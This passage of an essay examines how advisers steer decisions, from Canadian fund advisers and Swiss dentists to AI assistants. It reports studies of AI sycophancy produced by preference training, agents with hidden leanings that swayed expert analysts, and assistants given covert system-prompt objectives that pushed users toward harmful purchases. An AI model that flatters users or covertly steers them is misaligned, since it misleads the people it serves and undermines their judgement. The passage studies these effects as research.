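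These advisers steered their clients accidentally. Making them disclose their commissions or put the client's interests first would have done little to correct their mistaken belief, since they were already buying the same funds for themselves. Comparing what advisers do for themselves with what they do for clients can also expose those who know better. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite work by the economists Levitt and Syverson, who found that American estate agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them at higher prices, so the agents evidently know that waiting can bring a better offer.

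Linnainmaa and colleagues leave open the possibility that conflicts of interest do harm, since other advisers may be less sincere and firms in other countries may behave differently. They also note that a conflict could work through honest people if a firm hired advisers who already believed in its expensive products. A client who questioned such an adviser would find him sincere. They think this kind of hiring did not happen in their sample, whose advisers were independent franchisees and not employees, but it is a serious possibility elsewhere.

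### Dentists and the patient who needed no filling

A patient who gets a filling cannot easily find out whether he needed it. This makes dentistry a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) measured how often dentists recommend unnecessary treatment by sending one test patient, with the same X-ray each time, to 180 randomly selected dentists in Switzerland. He had slight decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. According to the Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers, it should not have been drilled.

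Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended unnecessary treatment. In their 2017 draft, Gottschalk and colleagues put the average cost of that treatment at 535 Swiss francs, about $550 at the time. These dentists each proposed between one and six fillings, but they disagreed about which teeth to fill, naming 13 different teeth in total.

Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend unnecessary fillings, with the chance falling by more than one percentage point for each extra day of waiting for the next appointment. Some dentists seem to have recommended treatment to fill empty appointments. But the researchers could not assign waiting times at random, so dentists with poor judgement may also have had fewer patients. The 13 teeth are harder to explain by money alone, and some of these dentists may have sincerely misread the X-ray.

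In some visits, the patient told the dentist that he had uploaded his X-ray to an internet platform and expected a diagnosis from it. Knowing that someone else would soon look at the case made no significant difference to how often dentists made unnecessary recommendations. Showing some knowledge had a much larger effect in a study of Chinese hospitals that Gottschalk and colleagues discuss. Test patients described flu-like symptoms, and signalling that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics cut the antibiotic prescription rate from 64% to 39%.

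The difference may be that the rule about antibiotics applies to anyone with flu, so a patient can learn it before he sees the doctor, whereas a diagnosis from an X-ray depends on the particular tooth. Similarly, the chief executive can learn some general facts about acquisitions and make it clear to her advisers that she knows them, but she can't learn from those facts whether this competitor's customers are likely to leave.

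### Experts who do not care about the truth

Christiano has proposed experiments that put the client in a harder position, relying on indifferent human experts. He wants to run the experiments before AI systems are good enough to test. On Arbital, he gives the example of a user choosing financial products with "help" from finance professionals who care about neither her nor the truth. The subject is full of unfamiliar concepts and difficult reasoning, and she has little time. She wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared, but she controls only what she rewards them for.

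She could, for instance, get a recommendation from one expert, ask another to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive. Christiano suggests testing such schemes in sessions of perhaps two to eight hours, with a few experts, a hard question, and a judge who does not understand the field. The experts could compete for play money, as long as they try in good faith to win. Playing repeatedly against different judges and comparing notes afterwards would help them discover which tricks work. The researchers would then compare the judge's answers with what the experts would have answered, or with the truth where somebody knows it.

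The Canadian advisers' clients made much the same decisions as the advisers would have made for themselves, so the advice was a success when compared with the experts' own answers, but it trailed an index by 3% a year. A test that treats experts' opinions as the correct answer can detect experts who mislead the user, but it will miss a mistake that the experts share.

Control over advisers' rewards also helps less than it first appears to. An investor could at least reward what she wants by paying advisers according to their long-run returns after fees, but a patient has no comparable measure. If he pays the more persuasive of two dentists, he is rewarding persuasion and has to hope that the truth is easier to argue for.

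Christiano also expects that human volunteers may follow the norms of polite discussion even when breaking them would let them win, or may not be very good at deception. A scheme that worked on them might therefore fail on an AI system with neither limitation.

### Where AI assistants differ from human advisers

A banker who recommends a disastrous purchase may lose his clients, his job or a lawsuit. An AI assistant has no career or personal reputation, and nobody can sue it, although its developer has a reputation to protect and may be liable in some cases. The Canadian advisers and Swiss dentists also had careers or practices to lose, but concern for reputation restrains an adviser only to the extent that clients can recognise bad advice. For credence goods, clients therefore lose less protection when they rely on an AI assistant instead of a human adviser.

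The scale of AI assistants may matter more. The Canadian advisers had a little over 100 clients each on average, and they did not all make the same mistakes. In their draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues sorted advisers by the returns on their personal portfolios before fees, and found that clients of the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the top tenth. Millions of people may use a single AI assistant, and if its answers reflect the same mistaken belief about active funds, they can spread that belief to all of them. Users would also find the mistake harder to notice, because their friends would be getting the same advice.

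AI systems may also come to surpass their users in ability by much more than a banker surpasses a chief executive. Christiano worries less about the size of this gap than about AI systems thinking in unfamiliar ways, because he reasons that human work on controlling them will probably no longer matter once they are that far ahead. A chief executive can guess at a banker's likely mistakes because she has met bankers and knows what people want, but her guesses about a machine's mistakes are likely to be worse. AI systems may also be worse than human experts at some things, including explaining how they reached a conclusion.

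Economics helps only a little with this gap. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that research on principals and agents (bosses and those who act for them) is strong evidence against extremely large losses from delegating to AI systems. Economists measure the problem by "agency rents", the extra that an agent can keep because the boss cannot fully watch him. In their models, rents are usually modest, but they grow as tasks become more complex and shrink when agents compete. Competition between AI assistants could be intense because a company can easily copy an AI system.

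These models usually assume, however, that the boss knows every action open to the agent, even if she cannot see which one he takes. Very few describe a boss who reasons less well than her agent. It is easy to write a model in which the boss does not know all the agent's options. Suppose a chief executive rewards an assistant for raising next year's reported profit, and does not realise that it can do so by recommending cuts to maintenance. It will recommend the cuts, which will leave her worse off later. This result follows so directly from her ignorance that economists have had little reason to study it. The modest rents in the usual models are therefore weak evidence about an adviser who can think of things the client cannot. Many of the models also assume that courts can enforce a contract against the agent, which is less reasonable for a very capable AI system than for a banker.

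Other differences favour the client. Gottschalk and colleagues needed 180 appointments to learn how often dentists recommend unnecessary fillings, and they could not show a dentist the same X-ray again with no memory of the first time. With an AI assistant, a company can restart from the same state, submit the same accounts 180 times, and change one detail, such as whether the chief executive sounds keen to buy. But the answers are not 180 independent opinions. If the assistant always overestimates growth, all 180 will contain the same error, and testing will reveal it only where somebody already knows the right growth rate.

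Supervision is also cheaper in one respect. The finance director slackened when the chief executive began to investigate, because she might overrule him. There is no obvious reason for an AI assistant to search less thoroughly on that account. Suppose that it always finds out the facts, and that its favourite purchase is no better for her than his, worth $6 million on average:

| Chance that she learns the facts herself | Expected gain with the finance director | Expected gain with the assistant |
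|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 20% | $5.8 million | $6.8 million |
| 50% | $6.5 million | $8.0 million |
| 80% | $8.2 million | $9.2 million |

With the assistant, even a little investigation helps. Aghion and Tirole's argument for overloading a boss depends on keeping subordinates motivated, so it doesn't justify leaving a machine unsupervised. The boss still has to find time to investigate, which the table doesn't include.

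Developers can also train an AI system on incentives of their choosing, more thoroughly than any employer can with a person. Christiano's user has this power because she stands in for the system's designer, whereas the chief executive is only a customer. She can write instructions and change suppliers, but the developer decided what the training rewarded, and she may not know what that was. A developer could also choose, from several honest versions of an assistant, the one whose opinions happen to sell more, as Linnainmaa and colleagues suspect some advisory firms do with advisers.

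### Whether the executive can ignore the advice

Some people who think about AI oversight find it reassuring if a human is the chief executive and the AI systems only advise her. They reason that she can ignore all of them and decide alone, so she should do at least as well as she would without them.

That is true if she decides to ignore them before she has read anything, but she then loses the good advice along with the bad. In the earlier example of 100 companies, she was right about 70 without any advice. Suppose an assistant would be right about 90. If she ignores it to avoid its ten errors, she makes 20 fewer correct decisions. To do better than 90, she would have to ignore the assistant mainly in the ten cases where it is wrong, and she asked for help because she could not pick those out. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss approves her subordinate's proposals for much the same reason.

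Once the executive has read the advice, she also can't decide as if she hadn't. Even if she rejects the recommendation to buy the competitor, she may still be choosing from the assistant's list of options with its growth forecast in mind. If two copies of her, one with the assistant's help and one without, reached different decisions, either could be wrong. The copy without help might know too little about the company. The assistant might have misled the other copy, which would feel to her the same as learning something.

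## Accidental steering by AI assistants

An AI assistant may favour buying the competitor even though it earns no fee if the chief executive does so. Developers train assistants partly on what people like to read, and people sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a right one. A bias learned this way matters only if it changes the decision, and experiments from 2026 had mixed results on how often it does. In one, experts mostly adopted whichever method their AI system favoured. In others, people who consulted a chatbot that tended to agree with them decided much as they would have anyway, or moved slightly away from their first inclination.

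### How training rewards agreement

A developer first trains a language model on a huge collection of text, then adjusts it to give the kind of answer people want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of doing this. People say which answers they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices. The developer then uses these predictions as the training signal, the score that determines which of the assistant's habits are strengthened or weakened.

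Suppose raters compare two memos about the competitor. One correctly warns that the competitor's customers are leaving. The other misses this and agrees with the chief executive that the competitor is a bargain. In 10% of comparisons, the rater spots the mistake and picks the correct memo. In the other 90%, the rater cannot tell which memo is right and two times in three picks the one that agrees with the chief executive. The wrong memo therefore wins 0.9 × 2/3, or 60%, of the comparisons. It would win less than half only if raters spotted the mistake more than a quarter of the time.

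Training can turn this modest majority into a near-certainty. In a widely used version, the developer rewards the assistant for a high predicted score and penalises it for straying from the way it wrote before. If the penalty has strength β, the assistant earns the most reward when:

new odds of the agreeable memo = old odds × (60/40)^(1/β)

If the assistant originally wrote both kinds of memo equally often and β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, against the correct memo. The correct memo won 40% of the comparisons, but the assistant now writes it less than 2% of the time. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, and a developer can choose a stronger penalty. The same arithmetic applies to a confident tone or anything else raters favour when they cannot check the content.

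In 2024 Wen and co-authors reported that language models trained with human feedback had become more convincing to people without becoming more correct. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often include training examples generated from a written description of how the model should behave, though human feedback is still central. They also tested a preference model that its developer had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices.

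Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. In their main experiment, people found that a chatbot deliberately made more sycophantic was less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. A developer who trains on users' reactions therefore has some reason to avoid constant flattery. But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so users' preferences may keep sycophancy at its present level rather than reduce it.

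Users are unlikely to complain of manipulation when an assistant steers them by agreeing with them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that the more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was. The correlation was about −0.4 for both human and AI advisers.

An assistant can also have leanings unrelated to pleasing the user. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examines AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and running the code for a data analysis. The researchers gave agents identical numbers and changed only what the numbers supposedly described. The agents analysed them differently, even though nobody had told them which conclusion to favour. The effect was clearest in a medical task and weaker in tasks about elections and geopolitics.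 An agent valuing the competitor might similarly interpret the same sales figures more favourably for a software company than for a printing company, and the chief executive would find no mention of that preference in the valuation.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin measured how much such a leaning carries over to experts who use the agent. They asked 50 professional analysts to do a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether its advisory programme made farms more productive, and whether to expand or end it. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, all the analysts had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates what a programme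 caused from what would have happened anyway.

To reach a recommendation, each analyst made four choices of method, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. For every analyst and every choice, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. Without telling the analysts, they instructed the agent to argue for that option but not to misrepresent the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

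Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes the options, and OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* gives the results for each choice:

| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or each farm equally | 90% |
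| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels of productivity, or changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

On average, analysts' choices matched the agent's leaning 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched it about half the time, so the useful comparison is between analysts whose agents favoured opposite options. If 86 in 100 choose an option when the agent favours it, and 14 in 100 choose it when the agent favours the other one, the agent's leaning has changed the choice of 72 analysts in 100.

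Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% is a rough measure of how often analysts change their minds without opposition.

A coin flip also decided which final recommendation each agent favoured, but this had much less effect. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the programme. This 18-point difference compares with 72 points for the methods. With about 25 analysts on each side, the margin of error is around 27 points, so the true effect could be zero or quite large.

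TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports significance tests for the whole range of recommendations, which included prolonging the programme. Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the direction of the agent's leaning. Without adjustments, the p-value was 0.037, meaning that a difference at least this large in that direction would arise about 4% of the time if the leaning had no effect. In the main model, which adjusted for some of the analysts' characteristics, it was 0.069, above the conventional limit of 0.05. One-tailed tests are defensible here because the researchers had good reason to expect that direction, but two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values.

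The researchers' explanation is that, by the end, analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with. The programme needed to raise productivity by 3–4%, and it is hard to argue against the result of such a comparison. But the numbers came from the four earlier choices, where the agent had been very persuasive. An agent could therefore influence the recommendation without arguing for it.

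When analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned that an AI system had supplied them. Of those who answered a closing questionnaire, 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. The agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who credited it with the larger role. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest.

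Experts have misjudged influence in this way without any AI system. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the prices influenced them as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, whereas the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement. Turner concludes from the Anthropic experiment that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence. If a director asks the chief executive whether the valuation is her own work, the chief executive may sincerely but mistakenly say yes.

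The experiment provides less evidence on whether the agent did more good than harm. Another 11 analysts worked without one. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the analysts with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 with an agent. But the 11 had chosen to work alone, and they had less experience on average. The agent may well have prevented some errors, but this comparison cannot separate its help from the difference in experience.

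It is also uncertain how far the 86% applies to ordinary work. The researchers deliberately gave the agent strong leanings so that they could measure the effect, and an everyday agent may argue less insistently or have no preference. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered only one task. Anthropic also studied its own product, though the result was unflattering.

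### Whether the analysts made a mistake

TecnoAndroid points out that people can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence. Every analyst who followed the agent ended up with a method that colleagues could defend. Many probably had no settled view to abandon, because experts often form their opinion of a method while they work. If a respected colleague had made the same case for measuring yield per hectare, nobody would call agreeing with that colleague a failure.

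But an analyst who chose yield per hectare because of the agent's argument would probably have chosen yield per unit of cost if the coin had landed the other way. Either way, she would have had a good argument based on true, relevant reasons. Which half of the case she heard depended on the coin, not on the merits of either option. The agent therefore steered her, even though she could explain her choice and everything in her explanation was correct.

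The choice of method matters most when defensible methods give different answers. If both measures show that the programme works, the cooperative loses nothing. The competitor, however, looked like a bargain at 3% growth and too expensive at 2%, and a competent analyst might defend either figure. If the assistant makes a good case for 3%, the chief executive is not foolish to accept it, but she should know that an equally respectable assumption would reverse her decision. Turner makes a similar point about data analysis, which can look sound while depending heavily on judgement calls that its author barely considered.

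A leaning can also do damage when many people use the same assistant, even if each of them makes a reasonable choice. OBOZ.UA describes the researchers' concern that separate teams could reach conclusions that look independent but rest on one model's preferences. Suppose many teams assess the farming programme and their agents all favour the same four options. If we treat the choices as independent, 55% of teams will choose all four (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81). If teams were evenly split on each choice, only one in 16 would do so. The cooperative would see broad agreement among experts and have less reason to ask whether a different method would change the result.

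### Agreeable advice and the decisions that follow it

The agents in that experiment pushed analysts towards a side chosen in advance, whereas a sycophantic assistant takes whichever side the user already favours. The fear is that this will make people more extreme. A 2026 study of 11 language models by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that the models were more sycophantic than people. The researchers also concluded from their experiments that sycophantic AI causes the harms named in the title.

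Both findings have attracted objections. Maier and colleagues object that the human responses used for comparison came overwhelmingly from Reddit, a discussion site where people expect to argue. An assistant could be more agreeable than Reddit users without being more agreeable than a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann object to the experiments on behaviour, in which people who discussed a past conflict with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic were less willing to repair it than people whose chatbot was instructed to be the opposite. This shows that a chatbot's manner can change what people say they will do, but not that the sycophantic chatbot left them worse off than no chatbot, since the more challenging version might account for the whole difference.

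Conlon and Schwardmann included a group with no chatbot. They recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each one ten of 30 decision problems, such as investing money, choosing how much to give to a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. A random draw then determined whether they decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Many of the decisions carried real payments, though usually only a few dollars.

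The ordinary chatbot's advice was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and in all 30 problems it agreed with and flattered participants more than it disagreed with or criticised them. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, their choices were about one standard deviation apart, and a conversation with the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimated gap was narrower in 25 of the 30 problems, and only one problem, about how much to pay for coffee, showed a marginally significant widening.

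Few people expected this. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

A likely explanation is that people have already thought of the arguments on their own side. Suppose the chief executive wants to buy the competitor and can already give three reasons. The assistant lists five reasons to buy, including her three, and three reasons not to. Most of the list supports her, as in the experiment, but it gives her more reason to hesitate because she has learned two new arguments for buying and three against.

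Greater sycophancy did cancel the moderating effect of the information. When the chatbot was instructed to build confidence, 77% of its considerations supported the participant, and the gap between the two sides was almost the same as without a chatbot.

On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors, by 0.12 standard deviations, and made them more certain of their answers. The more sycophantic chatbot made people even more certain but reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. This is worrying for a chief executive, because she may take her confidence as a sign that the assistant has helped her.

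These short conversations about small sums may not resemble months of work on one acquisition. The experiment also measured whether people moved towards or away from their own leanings, so it was not designed to detect an assistant that moves everyone in the same direction. If a chatbot persuaded every participant to put 10 percentage points more of their money into shares, the gap between those who had wanted to invest a lot and those who had wanted to invest little would stay the same.

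Maier and colleagues studied generosity, where they could detect a shift in one direction. They entered participants in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was a person.

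ChatGPT affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never challenged a plan outright. Participants found it much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Talking to ChatGPT made no detectable difference to how much they donated. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice.

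The lack of a significant effect is not strong evidence that the effect is zero. Based on the published figures, people advised by ChatGPT could plausibly have donated anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more than people given no advice, and £10 is a third of the average donation. The researchers' own analysis found only weak evidence that ChatGPT made no difference compared with no advice, and somewhat better evidence that it did not differ from a human adviser.

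When asked directly how much to donate, ChatGPT gave away the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation with a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It seems to have abandoned a very strong preference to accommodate the person it was talking to.

### Distorted judgement in real conversations

Experiments last minutes and usually exclude people in distress. Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. Losing a skill or deferring to an expert does not necessarily make someone disempowered in this sense.

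A single conversation rarely shows what a person's values are or what she did next, so the study mainly measures *potential* for disempowerment. A language model graded each relevant conversation on three scales:

- Reality distortion runs from the assistant leaving a minor error uncorrected to it confirming a delusion or inventing information.
- Value judgement distortion begins with a user who occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values, and becomes severe when she systematically leaves moral judgement to it.
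- Action distortion becomes severe when a user hands over many decisions across different parts of her life.

Severe cases were rare, but even a low rate can affect many people. The most common type, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software development.

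The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages the assistant had written, and immediately regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. Others adopted conspiracy theories and mostly kept believing them. These rates are probably too low, since users rarely return to the same conversation to report that advice went badly, and people who are still deceived cannot report it.

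Reality distortion came mostly from the assistant agreeing too readily, and less often from outright invention. Typically, a user asked the assistant to confirm a suspicion, received confirmation, and built a larger suspicion on it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, spent a few minutes on a problem that someone else had worded, with a fixed set of answers. A chatbot that raises one neglected objection may moderate a person's view of an investment, but a user who returns 40 times for reassurance can keep the conversation away from objections.

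Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the behaviour the study warns about. The ratings seem to conflict with the finding that people enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less. This may be partly because people who seek reassurance about their own lives want something different from people paid to solve a decision problem. Also, only some users leave ratings. Among rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person giving feedback had changed.

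The model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a mild case could still be rated moderate. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how the same people would have fared without an assistant.

The low rates outside personal matters are less reassuring for the chief executive than they seem, because the study checked for delusions, moral dependence and delegated life decisions. If an assistant gave her accurate reasons for assuming 3% growth and never mentioned the case for 2%, the conversation might receive no adverse grade. The same is true of most of what happened to the 50 analysts.

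### Why the effects differ so much

The experiments asked people different kinds of question, and the AI systems took different sides:

| Decision | View beforehand | Side the AI system took | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' choice of method | Some had stated one | Set by coin flip | 86% chose the agent's option |
| Analysts' final recommendation | Numerical results and a threshold to meet | Set by coin flip | 54% against 36% recommended expansion |
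| The 30 problems of Conlon and Schwardmann | Everyone stated a leaning | Mostly the user's | Choices moved slightly away from the leaning |
| The donation in Maier and colleagues | Everyone with an adviser named an amount | Mostly the user's | No detectable change |

People are easier to influence when a question has no clear right answer. When both methods were defensible, analysts had little basis for rejecting the agent's argument, and when they had a threshold, the effect shrank. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because there is also no factual answer to how much of a £97 prize someone ought to give away, and ChatGPT barely changed those decisions.

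People deciding about a donation, however, know something about their own wishes. The amount that participants named before the conversation strongly predicted what they finally gave. Few analysts probably felt as strongly about weighting farms by production, but having a prior view still protected them partly. When the agent disagreed with an analyst's stated view, 60% switched to its option, and when it agreed, 94% stayed. On average, about 77% of analysts with a stated view ended up with the agent's option. Analysts without one must have followed the agent more often than 77% of the time, because the overall figure was 86%. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how well they knew the methods.

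The side that the AI system takes probably matters most. The analysts' agents had instructions to argue for one option even when the analyst preferred the other. ChatGPT favoured giving everything to charity, but gave way to people who wanted to keep most of the money. Sycophancy may protect a user from the assistant's own leanings, because an assistant that goes along with her view has less opportunity to impose another. But if she has no view on a question, she may simply adopt whatever the assistant happens to favour.

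None of these experiments varied all three conditions together, so this explanation is still a conjecture. A direct test would give assistants with no assigned leaning to people with and without a prior view, and compare how closely their decisions matched what the assistant would have chosen alone. If the conjecture is right, the chief executive is easier to steer on some parts of the valuation than on others. She has dealt with the competitor's customers for years, so an assistant that flatters her will mostly repeat her own opinion of them, perhaps adding an objection or two she had missed. But she has never had an opinion about long-term growth rates, and may accept 3% without realizing that she had a choice to make.

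## Deliberate steering through an AI assistant

The agents that swayed the 50 analysts favoured certain methods because researchers had instructed them to. Other people could write such instructions for profit. Four parties could deliberately steer the chief executive: the company that makes her assistant, a business or government that offers it to her with its own instructions, an outsider who gets it to read or learn from slanted material, and the AI system itself, if training has left it with aims nobody intended. In experiments, people often chose what an assistant with a hidden aim was promoting, and few of them noticed. But the stakes were small, and some of the effects had almost disappeared months later.

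### The company that makes the assistant

A developer can profit from an assistant's recommendations by selling advertising or favouring its own products. OpenAI launched advertising in its assistant, ChatGPT, in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads are now available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns. Many seem to have left, since AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers in early October. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion. In it, OpenAI also tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT to make choices, such as which software to buy for their business.

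The advertisements appear only on the Free and Go plans, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, so a chief executive with a Plus, Pro or Enterprise subscription would see none. OpenAI says it keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, but AdExchanger reports that they have become harder to recognise. An early version put each advertisement in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, whereas the latest has no box and a label off to the side. In September OpenAI also began testing agents sponsored by businesses, which could make advertising harder to tell apart from ChatGPT's answers if the agents also give advice.

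An experiment on book buying suggests that the separation matters a great deal. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose, from a real catalogue, a book that they would then receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine and others talked to an assistant running on one of five AI models.

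| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

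The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting these books first had little effect, but the assistant's persuasion had a much larger effect. Assuming it put nobody off sponsored books, it persuaded half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book with the search engine: (61.2 − 22.4) ÷ (100 − 22.4) = 50%. The warning and labels lowered the rate of sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the assistant concealed its purpose, it persuaded about a quarter of these people, and only 15% of participants reported any bias.

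It is less clear that the buyers were worse off. Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their book for $1, and about a third kept it regardless of how the shop had promoted it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. A real advertiser may pay most to promote something that would sell poorly on its merits.

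Developers could also have political reasons to steer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if both sides of a contest have the same AI systems, developers could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Someone's political slant has reached users at least once. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed quickly because the remarks were so out of place, but a slant confined to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

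### The business or government that deploys it

Many people use an AI model through another organisation's product, such as a bank's app or a government website. That organisation writes a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation starts and is normally hidden from the user. A bank that earns a fee when deals close could instruct its assistant to present purchases favourably, and a government could instruct its assistant to defend a policy.

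In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how such an instruction affects people who ask for help. They gave 233 participants invented problems about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees.

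Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A neutral version was meant to help. A second had a hidden objective to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics.

With the hidden objective, people switched to a harmful purchase in about 61% of cases. For the neutral assistant, the paper gives 28% in its results section and 36% in its abstract, which also gives a slightly different figure for the hidden objective. The hidden objective therefore added between 26 and 33 percentage points. For emotional problems, the rate of switching to a harmful option was 42% with the hidden objective and 13% with the neutral assistant. People whose assistant had the hidden objective also missed out on good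 advice. When discussing purchases, 5% of them switched to the best option, compared with 32% of those with the neutral assistant.

The list of tactics did not make the assistant any more effective at changing decisions, so a bank would need only a sentence or two in the system prompt to steer customers, not expertise in psychology. The list may, however, have made the steering easier to notice. Among participants who discussed purchases, 29% of those using the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden objective and none of those with the neutral assistant. Most participants in every group still called their assistant helpful.

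These choices were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by making a bad one. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) added small sums of money in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants divided an imaginary investment between a safe and a risky fund, took a position on a public policy, or chose between two food supplements. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one side, or read a set of cards that favoured one side.

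Participants could afterwards commit part of a small bonus to their choice. The counts that Akbulut and colleagues publish give these percentages for an AI model that had instructions not to deceive anyone:

| Topic | Changed sides after cards | Changed sides after AI | Committed money after cards | Committed money after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 12% | 15% |
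| Health | 46% | 41% | 10% | 10% |

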